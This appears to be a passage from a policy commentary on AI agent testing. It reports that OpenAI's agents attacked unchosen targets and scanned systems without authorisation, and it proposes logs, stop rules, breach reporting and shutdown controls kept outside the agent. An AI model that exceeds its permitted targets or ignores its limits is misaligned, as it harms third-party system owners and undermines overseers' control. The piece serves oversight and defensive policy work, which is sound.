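| Keep detailed, tamper-proof logs | Would help expose a false denial like the one in October |
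| Allow fewer targets | OpenAI's agents attacked companies that nobody had chosen as targets |
| Increase penalties for breach of contract, negligence and recklessness | Gives companies a reason to stop a test sooner |
| Report more strictly when an agent exceeds its limits | Might have shortened the delay in the Medicare case |

Just Security rightly calls for monitoring and shutdown controls before testing starts, but neither helps much unless somebody has decided beforehand which events require a halt. OpenAI's on-call staff had the information they needed on 27 June and used their judgement. A fixed rule to stop the test after any unauthorised scanning would have caused OpenAI some delay and might have prevented the breach.

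The reporting proposal would send reports to congressional committees, with as much public disclosure as possible. Like the programme's own rules, it would not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected computer, who may need to check records and change passwords that day.

Just Security recommends that operators have technical means of constraining or stopping an agent, and describes these as built into the AI system. Given the October cases, it would be safer to put them on separate machines that the agent has no permission to change. It would also be safer to enforce the list of permitted targets outside the agent. An agent that has only been told which servers it may touch can misread or ignore the list, but it will find it much harder to reach a server that the network won't connect it to.
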